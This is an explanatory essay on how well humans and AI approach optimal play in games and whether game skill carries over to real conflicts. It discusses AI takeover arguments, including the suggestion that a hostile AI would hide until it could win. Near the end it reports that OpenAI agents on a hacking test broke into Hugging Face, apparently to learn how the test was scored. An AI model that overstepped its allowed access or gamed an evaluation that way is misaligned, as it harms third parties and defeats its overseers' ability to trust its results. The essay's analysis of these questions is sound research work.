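As in the row-and-column game in the first section, the minimax mixture gives the same result against either choice by the opponent. Based on the unrounded figures, the best strategy for a kicker is to aim for the easier side 61% of the time, which leads to a goal about 80% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. The kickers actually aimed there 60% of the time. The goalkeepers should have covered that side 58% of the time, and they did. Palacios-Huerta also found no pattern from one kick to the next that an opponent could have used.

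No study of a real contest has found human play closer to optimal than this. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij tested whether the result holds in a different setting by having Spanish soccer professionals play abstract games in a laboratory. The games had a similar structure but made no mention of soccer. They reported that the professionals again played close to minimax, while students without that experience did worse.

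Levitt and List disagreed here too. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), they and David Reiley tested students, bridge professionals, world-class poker players and American professional soccer players. None of the four groups came close to minimax. The poker players' failure is particularly surprising because they have strong financial reasons to be good at bluffing unpredictably. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that professionals couldn't transfer their skill at randomizing from the field to the laboratory.

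John Wooders then reanalysed the Spanish data in *Does Experience Teach?* (2010). In one of the games, devised by Barry O'Neill, players choose between a joker and three number cards. Minimax players show the joker 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The professionals' overall frequencies were close to these. But a professional who had shown a card too often in the first half of the session tended to show it too rarely in the second, so the totals were closer to the minimax frequencies than chance would have produced. An opponent can partly predict such a player by working out which card is due. By Wooders's tests, the students were closer to minimax than the professionals were.

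This argument affects the field result less. A kicker takes perhaps a few penalties in a season, often against different goalkeepers, and, unlike players in the laboratory games, doesn't have to produce a long random sequence against someone who is watching for patterns.

### General-purpose models at the chessboard

A general-purpose model can fail at chess in several ways, which reflect different weaknesses and show up on different tests. It may lose track of where the pieces are and choose an illegal move, know the rules but miscalculate, or never submit an answer.

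Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena in 2025 to let AI models play one another. Chessdom, a chess news site, quotes the organizers as saying that the models in the first chess test worked only from text. They had no tools, no software checked whether a move was legal, and each pair played at least 40 times. OpenAI's o3 won an accompanying exhibition tournament. Chess.com reported that another entrant, Kimi K2, lost its match against o3 because it kept proposing illegal moves. Such a loss reflects how well a model keeps track of the board much more than the quality of its strategy.

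*LLM Chess* (2025) removed that difficulty. On each turn, a model could retrieve the current position and a list of legal moves before choosing one. Its opponent was either a program that moved at random or a chess engine. The paper still concluded that the best models of the time were less impressive at chess than their reasoning in other fields would suggest.

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess table, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) describes the models' written reasoning as full of ordinary chess ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which helped set up the contest, so readers may want to check this description against the games. The table only ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them plays well.

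Epoch AI's puzzles measure something closer to optimal play, because the answers come from Stockfish. A model receives the position as a line of text and may write up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) while it thinks. Its only tool submits a move. Illegal moves and legal blunders both count as wrong, so the score doesn't separate them. In December 2025 the best frontier model scored under 40%. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led a field of 55 with 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects such results.

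That is better than the five human players did together and worse than the best two of them did. The comparison is rough, because the humans' sample was slightly harder (models score about five percentage points lower on it than on the full set) and each person tried only 20 puzzles, so luck could easily have moved a person's score by 15 or 20 points. The best model seems to have been about as good at these puzzles as a strong amateur.

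Generality Labs, which audits AI tests, found that several versions of Anthropic's Claude often used up their token allowance without giving an answer, so some of the earlier failures didn't reflect chess ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the test that makes such models commit to a move, and reran every model it could. The new scores were broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, so Epoch AI no longer shows the old scores, including the 64%.

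A score of 64% can be far from near-optimal play, because even a modest error rate per move can mean losing nearly every game to an engine. Suppose a game contains five positions as hard as these, each with one good move, and a model has a 64% chance of finding each one. It will find all five in about 11% of games. Stockfish finds them all by definition, because Epoch AI used it to write the answer key. Five is only a guess, and a weaker opponent may not punish a mistake.

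Ratings also suggest that general-purpose models play far worse than the best chess engines. The Aggregate Digest reported that the top general-purpose model on another chess leaderboard in April 2026 was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with an Elo rating of 1874. The best engines are rated above 3500 on lists compiled from engine games. Elo ratings from different groups of players aren't strictly comparable, so the true gap could be a few hundred points larger or smaller. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the model would score less than one point in 10,000 games against one of these engines.

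The models in all of these results played unaided. Testing a model that is allowed to run Stockfish would show whether it can find and use an engine, not whether it can find good moves using its own general intelligence.

### Bluffing and adapting

Poker, unlike chess, requires a player to be unpredictable. In February 2026 Game Arena added a tournament in heads-up no-limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Lisý and Bowling had found large flaws in how bots played this game that a competition between bots had not revealed. A tournament among general-purpose models has the same limitation, because it shows which model wins but not how much a best response would win against each one.

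*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison by testing various models on 11,000 poker decisions and checking their answers against software that approximates equilibrium play. GPT-4 did best among the models without special training, agreeing with the software a little more than half the time. Training on poker decisions improved the smaller models a lot. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and agreement is an awkward measure in poker. In equilibrium a player is often indifferent between calling and folding, so disagreeing with the software may not reduce the player's expected winnings. A model could also match the software's most common action every time and still be badly exploitable, because it would never choose a different action in the same situation.

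Playing each action in the right proportion is a separate skill. In *How Random is Random?*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models to produce sequences of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed most of the biases that people show when they try to be random, often more strongly, while the older GPT-3.5 was more random, so greater general ability didn't help here. The models may have picked up these biases from the human writing they learned from. This is the easiest weakness in this section to fix, since a model that can run one line of code can draw a proper random number. The model still has to know which probabilities to use, which is the hard part in no-limit poker.

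Adapting to a partner is harder to hand over to a tool. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) tested several models in ten-round games against each other, simple programmed strategies and people. GPT-4 did well in Prisoner's Dilemma-type games, which reward self-interest. However, after the other player defected once, it kept defecting, even when that player had gone back to cooperating.

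GPT-4 did badly in a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A natural solution is to take turns. When the other player alternated, GPT-4 mostly kept choosing its own favourite, so it failed to coordinate in every second round. Yet it could predict the other player's next choice when asked, and when Akata and colleagues had it predict before choosing, it coordinated much better, including with people. The models in this study are about three years old, so the results are poor evidence of how current ones would play. But they do show that a player can predict correctly and still not act on the prediction, a possibility often left out of arguments that intelligence leads to best responses.

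Game Arena's third game, Werewolf, tests some of these skills together. Villagers try to identify the hidden werewolves through conversation, while the werewolves try to mislead them. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the two best models at this too, and could spot players whose votes didn't match their claims. Nobody knows what optimal play looks like when the moves are sentences, so we again can't tell from the ranking how close the models come to it.

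### Learning the rules of a new game

Some chess players fail at the race to 100, which suggests also testing how well a player handles a game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments with no instructions and no opponent trying to win. The player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is by trying things.

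At launch, people could solve every environment, and the best AI model scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored far higher, according to the trade publication R&D World. Its score varied with the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, returns its actions and manages its memory of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between steps.

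The model was the same in both cases, so more than a third of the possible score depended on how the surrounding software handled its memory. The Standard figure is the fair one for comparing models. The other figure shows what Astra can do with support designed for it, which might matter more to someone who wants to know how it would behave in practice.

ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed, whereas most tests count only the computing used. In the run with OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average, though the computing was expensive. These figures compare Astra with typical people, so a solution with half as many steps as a person's could still have twice as many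 as the shortest one.

This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can work out an unfamiliar game quickly, and it undermines any claim that such models only repeat games they have read about. It is weaker evidence that they would beat an opponent, because an environment with fixed rules stays the same while the player learns it, whereas an opponent can look for the player's weaknesses. KataGo had also mastered a game with fixed rules, but it lost to opponents who had studied how it played.

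### Is the gap closing?

General ability predicts better chess play in both people and machines, though the evidence for machines is harder to interpret. The models that lead at chess tend to be recent and strong at other things. In one issue of The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on Epoch AI's chess puzzles and second of 38 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it ranked 59th of 158 on a test of detecting nonsense, so skill in one area doesn't guarantee skill in another. Developers may also have trained newer models on more chess. Epoch AI's positions are new, so the models can't have memorized the answers, but extra practice could still have improved their scores. Psychologists have had the same trouble separating talent from training in human players.

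People aren't getting noticeably closer to optimal play through general ability, and where they do come close, as with penalty kicks, they have practised for years. Models are improving fast by comparison. The best score on the chess puzzles rose from under 40% to 64% in seven months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six, excluding the higher score from OpenAI's adapter. If this continues for another year, unaided general-purpose models may well find nearly all of the current puzzle moves. Epoch AI can generate harder puzzles, so a perfect score would mean only that a model agrees with Stockfish on fairly easy to fairly difficult positions, not that it could compete with Stockfish over a whole game.

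Progress towards being hard to exploit is much less clear, because these tests don't measure it. Anyone could measure it by running Lisý and Bowling's poker test on a general-purpose model. Like the poker bots of 2016, a model might rank first among its peers and still lose more in this test than it would by folding every hand.

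## How far does better play make up for fewer resources, bad luck and unpredictability?

A player who always found the best move could still lose. The opponent might have started with more resources, luck might favour the weaker side, or the result might depend on something that nobody could have predicted. Chess offers the best evidence about unequal starts, because strong players have long evened up games against weaker opponents by starting without some of their own pieces.

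### How much room is there above people?

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible one. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that headroom can be small for two opposite reasons. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that nobody could do them well, however intelligent. For example, computer simulations forecast the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate record.

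Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking ability and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. If it couldn't do something, no lesser intelligence could. They accept that many tasks leave plenty of room to outperform people. Chess is one of them, and the difference in skill between the best engines and people practically decides a game that starts equal.

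### An extra queen or an extra rook

In chess, a stronger player can take a handicap, such as starting without a queen, which is called playing "at odds of a queen". In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal played the chess engine Stockfish 14 to test how large a handicap would let an ordinary amateur win. Titotal's estimated rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's was about 3549, which on paper gave titotal less than one chance in a million from an equal start.

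When the engine started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. By the usual values (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn), titotal started with 39 points against 30. The plan was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. Trading all the bishops and knights leaves 27 points against 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50% and gives the engine fewer pieces to set traps with.

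Smaller handicaps gave results that the piece values don't predict. Stockfish won about half the games without its two bishops, together worth 6 points, and every game without a knight. Without a rook, worth 5, it won about 20 in a row before titotal drew a game, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late, so Stockfish could play the opening on nearly equal terms and win back material before the extra rook came into play.

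Extra pieces are also worth more to a player who knows how to use them. The article quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster then rated about 2400, who estimated that he could start without a knight against an 1800 player and have an even game. An 1800 player could do the same against a 1400 player, but an 1100 player only against a 900 player. A knight hardly matters among average eight-year-olds, because they lose pieces all the time.

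titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, with no hope of winning. By the same reasoning, titotal replied, Stockfish should obviously win without its queen, and it doesn't. Some shortage of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome. That is surely right, but the experiment measured how well Stockfish plays without a queen, which turned out to be far from the best an engine can do.

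### Playing for human mistakes

The chess programmer cosmobobak's distinction between avoiding errors and exploiting a particular opponent matters a great deal in a lost position. Suppose an engine has two moves, both of which lose against best play. The first loses to an obvious capture. The second wins unless the opponent finds a difficult sequence, which this opponent would do only 40% of the time. An engine that models its opponent as perfect rates the moves as equally bad, and may even prefer the first if it loses slightly less material. An engine that models human mistakes picks the second and wins 60% of the time.

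Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, now has versions built to play with missing pieces. Its developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume weaker replies. That helped, but Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks still played badly with large handicaps. When a bishop was missing, they seemed to evaluate the position as though the bishop were still there. So at queen odds, Stockfish may have both assumed replies that were too good and been unused to such positions.

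The developers then trained networks for odds games. Kaufman describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and a colleague has also described it. A Leela network plays hundreds of thousands of games against networks that imitate human players, always starting a piece down. A new network learns from these games how to play with the handicap and how people tend to respond. Its search can then look for moves that people are likely to answer wrongly.

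Searching for longer could make an ordinary chess program worse at setting traps, because it eventually finds the reply that defeats a trap and abandons it. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a way to prevent this, in which the search stops refining its predictions of the opponent's replies after a certain point. At queen odds, with 800 positions examined per move, this method won 57.81% of games, compared with 35.25% for the standard search. It also added about 150 rating points against people online.

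Only part of the improvement comes from exploiting people. The odds versions avoid even trades, and Lichess, which hosts them, shows one retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange. Kaufman argues in another thread that avoiding trades is sensible against anyone, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He says the odds versions also do better than normal engines against traditional engines, though probably by less than against people.

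### What happened when Leela played masters

Before these networks existed, a grandmaster could expect to beat an engine that started without one of its knights. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon recounts beating the engine Komodo 5–1. The table shows how Leela has done since 2024. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* gives the first three scores. The conditions of the first two matches come from Kaufman's *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* and from *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports the results of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players.

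| Date | Human side (rating) | Leela starts without | Human's thinking time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara (2701 at rapid) | A knight | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move at first | Navara 7–3 |
| 2024 | Awonder Liang (2687) | A knight | 10 minutes + 5 seconds at first | Leela 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin (2473) | A knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | Benjamin 4.5–3.5 |
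| By mid-2025 | Nakamura | A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Leela 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Leela 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Club players and masters (average 2166) | A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Leela 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 at blitz) | A queen, for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Xiong 20–14 |

Navara faced the early version, which had contempt but no special training. Benjamin beat a trained version. He had an hour on his clock, while Leela moved almost instantly, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked in a symmetrical formation, which engines have traditionally handled badly. Later he accepted draws in positions where he was ahead, to protect his match lead.

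The rook-odds event of November 2025 is probably the most informative. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the players met at a chess club and competed for prize money, so they had a reason to try hard and little chance to cheat. Leela won 18 of the 31 games and lost five. On Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97%, and some players scored more than 90% and still lost.

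Thinking time is also a resource, and it seems to help people a great deal. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that in its first three months, the knight-odds version of Leela Chess Zero won 178 games and drew two when both sides had a minute plus a second per move. In slower rapid games, it performed like a player rated about 2630. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, a gap of almost 600 points that the Leela Chess Zero project attributes to time. But the blitz opponents were some of the world's top 50 players, and Leela's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of the opposition because it allows early draws that weaker players accept. The effect of time alone may therefore be smaller.

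Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Xiong won a $300 prize that several other grandmasters tried and failed to win. Xiong lost more than he won on his first day, and he said his earlier practice against the queen-odds version had been quite helpful. People can also learn to exploit the engine's habits.

A much larger set of results comes from ordinary online games. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, sorted them by handicap, time limit and the human's rating, but warns that they probably overstate Leela's strength. Players who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while those who keep losing play on. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, and they may resign early because the games are unrated.

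Even allowing for this, a specialist engine can clearly manage with far fewer pieces than Stockfish needs. In late 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a person needs to be close to International Master strength to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. titotal, rated about 1100, had easily beaten Stockfish at the same odds, though fast play explains some of the difference. Leela still cannot make up for every handicap. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat it within about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

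Leela's success also depended on knowing its opponents. The networks that imitate people learned from large collections of human games. An agent in an unfamiliar conflict might have nothing comparable to practise on, though it could still use general techniques such as avoiding trades.

### Hoel's no-win scenario

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that a disadvantage at the start usually matters more than intelligence. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than people at everything people do. An average chess player would beat it if it had only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, he expects that great human players would beat the AI consistently if it started 30 seconds late. He also imagines a game called "Conquer the World", in which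 a lone agent has to defeat all the nations on earth. He argues that no strategy could win it reliably, because humanity has too many people and resources and is too chaotic to predict.

The chess step in Hoel's argument is safe, but the StarCraft step is a guess because Hoel reports no games. Odds chess, in which one side starts with fewer pieces, shows how wrong such guesses can be. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, it seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook could beat any engine.

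The last step depends on the starting position Hoel chose. One reader replied that people might hand over control voluntarily, because an AI's decisions seemed better than their own. A reader of titotal's article similarly questioned the assumption that people would catch a hostile AI early, since a clever one would stay hidden until it could win. Both readers accept that resources matter but question whether the AI would have so few when the conflict began.

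Hoel also claims that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex. Odds chess suggests the opposite, since Leela does best when the board is crowded and titotal did best by clearing it. But a crowded chessboard is complicated, not uncertain, so a player who calculates further can see more of what will happen. Hoel's claim is more plausible in settings where calculation doesn't help.

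### Twelve bounces

In pinball, calculation soon stops helping. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's article, works through a simplified version. Three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. A ball moves among them at constant speed without friction, and the aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks as long as possible.

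Suppose the ball travels parallel to its predicted path but a tiny distance *d* to one side. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it where the surface faces a slightly different direction, off by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is wrong by twice as much, at least 2*d*/*R*. After travelling the distance *L* to the next disk, it is at least 2*dL*/*R* from its predicted path. With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

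If a ball's starting position is off by the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss altogether. Greater precision can't prevent this, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's starting position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

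A more accurate launcher makes only a few more bounces predictable. If the launcher is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the error stays smaller than a disk's radius for six bounces. If it is 10,000 times more accurate, to the width of an atom, the error stays that small for 11. An intelligence that designed the second launcher would be much better than people at predicting the eighth bounce, but no better at predicting the twentieth.

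Systems like this, in which small errors grow exponentially, are called chaotic. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but it isn't known whether disturbances in them grow enough to change what a person does. Even an unpredictable system may have predictable averages. For example, a manipulator who could persuade six people in ten wouldn't need to predict which six if it didn't matter who was persuaded.

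### How many rounds does an edge need?

In a game of chance, a better player can expect to come out ahead eventually, but it may take a long time. Suppose they win each round independently with probability *p*. After *n* rounds, their lead averages (2*p* − 1)*n* rounds, but luck typically moves it up or down by about √*n*. The average lead grows faster than the effect of luck.

| Chance of winning one round | Rounds needed for a 95% chance of being ahead |
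|---|---|
| 75% | 9 |
| 60% | About 65 |
| 55% | About 270 |
| 51% | About 6,800 |

A player with a 51% chance of winning each round is very likely to be ahead after 10,000 rounds, but has only a 51% chance of winning a contest that happens once. Halving a small edge roughly quadruples the number of rounds the player needs to be as likely to finish ahead.

Fewer resources make luck more dangerous, because a player who starts with little may go broke before better play can make a difference. Suppose a clever player with 10 chips bets at even money against an opponent with 1,270 until one of them has everything, and the clever player wins each bet with probability 55%. If every bet is one chip, the clever player ends up with all the chips about 87% of the time, and the game lasts around 11,000 bets on average. If the clever player has to stake everything each time, they must win seven bets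 in a row, and the chance of that is about 1.5%. A player only as skilled as the opponent would have a chance of about 0.8% under either betting rule.

A modest edge can overcome an enormous shortage of resources in a long contest with small stakes, but it helps little in a short one with large stakes. The richer side therefore benefits from forcing an early decision. Trading pieces at queen odds has a similar effect, because it gives the player with the extra queen fewer chances to make mistakes.

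### Steering, correcting and finding other moves

An agent that can't predict something may be able to avoid depending on it. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that score well and return it to them, so the ball spends little time among the disks, where its path is hard to predict. In a contest, though, an opponent who expects to lose a predictable game can try to make it less predictable, and the cleverer player doesn't always decide where the contest takes place.

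The agent could also correct errors as they arise. In the pinball calculation, the player can't touch the ball after launching it. If the player could nudge it after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre by the next disk, where the player could reduce it again. This could keep the ball on course indefinitely. One of Hoel's readers made the more general point that intelligence can control some systems it can't predict, and that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast. This is a good answer to Hoel's question of how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. But the agent must notice and correct each error before it grows too large, which takes sensors, speed and enough physical power. An agent that starts with very little may lack all of these.

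The most serious objection to arguing from odds chess is Yudkowsky's observation that a chess program has far fewer options than an agent in the wider world. Leela can gain a new queen only by getting a pawn across the board, and it can't convert an opposing bishop to its own side. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent party in the real world. A comment on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* adds that breaking the rules of chess forfeits the game, unless the player can also coerce the opponent or the judges. Outside a game there may be no judges, and an agent that can acquire more resources can reduce its initial handicap.

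The other side has more options as well. titotal points out that people could attack an AI's servers, and that it would at first depend on people for electricity. Hoel argues that nobody, however clever, can solve a problem without enough data about it, so an agent may have to experiment to find out which of its new options work. Experiments take time and materials, and some would be hard to hide.

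## Do results from games carry over to markets, war and politics?

Results from games carry over best to tasks that people can turn into something like a game, where practice is easy to repeat and a computer can check the result. Few markets, wars or elections are like this. Machine-learning researchers and economists have given further reasons to doubt that a brilliant game player would dominate such contests, though most of those reasons have at least a partial answer. AI systems have now beaten skilled people at persuasion and at a board game in which players make and break alliances, but nobody has shown that these systems come close to the best possible play.

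### What a board game supplies

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's methods would generalize easily and called games "a very, very unusual thing".

| | Chess | A business negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed, and known to both sides | Either side can change the terms, bring in others or go to court |
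| Objective | A win, worth more than a draw | Profit, reputation and future dealings, which can conflict |
| Simulator | A program reproduces the effect of every move exactly | Nobody has an accurate model of how the other side will react |
| Repetition | Millions of practice games | Often one attempt, which affects the next |
| Actions | A short list of legal moves | Anything that either side can think of and carry out |

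AlphaZero relied on all five advantages. Outside games, even the objective can go wrong. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to engage people, and Domingos observed that racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Chelsea Finn, who was then training robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A simulator can teach a robot arm some basic physics, but the arm has to practice with real bottles to learn to screw on a cap.

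Some of these differences have mattered less than they seemed to in 2018. The article described StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, as too hard for AI, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. Fortune (2020) reported that another DeepMind program, MuZero, had learned to play chess, Go, shogi and many Atari video games at a superhuman level without being given the rules. This partly answers Cohen's point that AlphaZero was given the effect of each move in advance.

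MuZero could still practise by playing each game again from the beginning, and it always received the score. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) contrasts chess with a robot that has to find someone's office in a building it has never seen. Even with a perfect understanding of doors and corridors, the robot could lack the information it needs to choose the right corridor.

Another reply is that people can make real problems more like games. Quanta's article suggested protein folding as a candidate, because chemists know the rules fairly well but face too many possible shapes to search. AlphaFold later predicted protein structures very accurately, although it learned from known structures instead of playing against itself. Programming and mathematics can also be treated like games, because a computer can run the code or check the proof. This approach doesn't suit war, because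 a general can't repeat the same campaign to compare plans.

### Long plans in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted for the sake of argument that a machine might far outperform people in many fields. They doubted that this would let it win a struggle with humanity, because people would have AI tools too.

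They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software that passes a set of tests are short-term goals, since someone can judge the result on its own merits. Maximizing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, and nobody can be confident that a strategy for it is good until the company has tried it. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm needs better long-term strategy to win.

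Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage in long-term planning to be small. As with weather forecasts, the further ahead anyone looks, the less a sophisticated prediction improves on a rule of thumb. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. A business plan that relied on having such answers would soon fail, because competitors and customers do things that aren't in the plan.

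This conclusion doesn't follow from noise alone. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if the planner misjudges any of them. A planner who judges each step correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, and one who is right 95% of the time succeeds in 36%. Both usually fail, but the better planner succeeds about three times as often, and this ratio grows as plans get longer. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore also requires that the world be so unpredictable that greater ability can't raise accuracy on each step from 90% to 95%.

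Barak and Edelman support this claim with data on Swedish men who took the army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, executives would come from the top 0.1%. In the same data, though, executives' average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Boards also select for experience and connections, so an average score doesn't show what more intelligence would add. Edelman, posting as benedelman, later agreed that the argument about executives might be the weakest in the article.

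In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that wealth and technology accumulate, so a planner who wants more of both over the next 20 years doesn't have to foresee every fluctuation. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule would capture the predictable part of such a trend, and that the rest is noise. His answer is convincing for a rule like "save and invest", which anybody can follow, but less convincing for working out which technology to develop, where nobody has a simple rule.

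Another reader said the benefit of intelligence lies at intermediate time horizons, where good predictions are possible but hard, as with the eighth bounce in the pinball example. This view is consistent with much of Barak and Edelman's picture, but many campaigns, takeovers and elections may fall within that range.

### What has happened since 2022

Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in fields including software engineering and hacking, and it has since improved greatly at both. Their account of training has held up less well. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings because a program can hit a dead end before it reaches a reward. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a program reaches a reward 100 steps away in 37% of attempts, but one 1,000 steps away in only 0.004%. Chess avoids the problem because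 a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Developers have since found other tasks that a program can retry, and now use reinforcement learning to train general-purpose models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

Models can also complete much longer tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) run from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. These are mostly programming tasks that a computer can score, so they are still short-term in Barak and Edelman's terms. Practice on long programming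 tasks prepares a model for a ten-year strategy only if somebody can judge the strategy before the ten years are over.

People will have AI tools too, but those tools have to do what their users want. Kosoy pointed out that a defender would have to tell its tools precisely what to prevent, which is hard outside software. Another commenter worried about training AI on results, because developers who reward whatever looks successful may also reward systems that interfere with how people measure success. The commenter guessed there was a 40% chance of this becoming a significant problem.

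A milder version of it has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Their task was short-term and they had no evident long-term plan, yet they did something their developers hadn't intended. Barak and Edelman also hoped that engineers could extract safe short-term tools from a system with long-term goals, but Edelman later accepted that this was probably extremely hard.

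### Is chess the exception?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people draw the wrong conclusions from chess about what AI can do elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that most real tasks don't depend on rapid calculation. In slides for a World Bank presentation, Narayanan listed three kinds of limit on human ability: chess players lack computing power, writing has limits that greater ability wouldn't remove, and medical researchers lack knowledge that they can get only by doing more research.

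Narayanan and Kapoor think that people already perform close to the best possible level in many areas because of "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody could predict. They predict that AI won't be able to forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover war.

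They also say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, objects that this is true by definition, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. It cites "centaur" chess, where a person and an engine play as a team. Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that such teams were stronger than an engine alone, but the human partner had probably stopped being useful by about 2013.

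A team that always plays the engine's move does as well as the engine, but the person adds nothing. A person helps when they can tell which of the engine's moves to reject. For instance, an amateur who knew about the ring attack could have saved KataGo from it. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a weaker partner can help, but that partner must know about the engine's weakness. Chess players no longer seem to find enough weaknesses in the best engines to be worth consulting.

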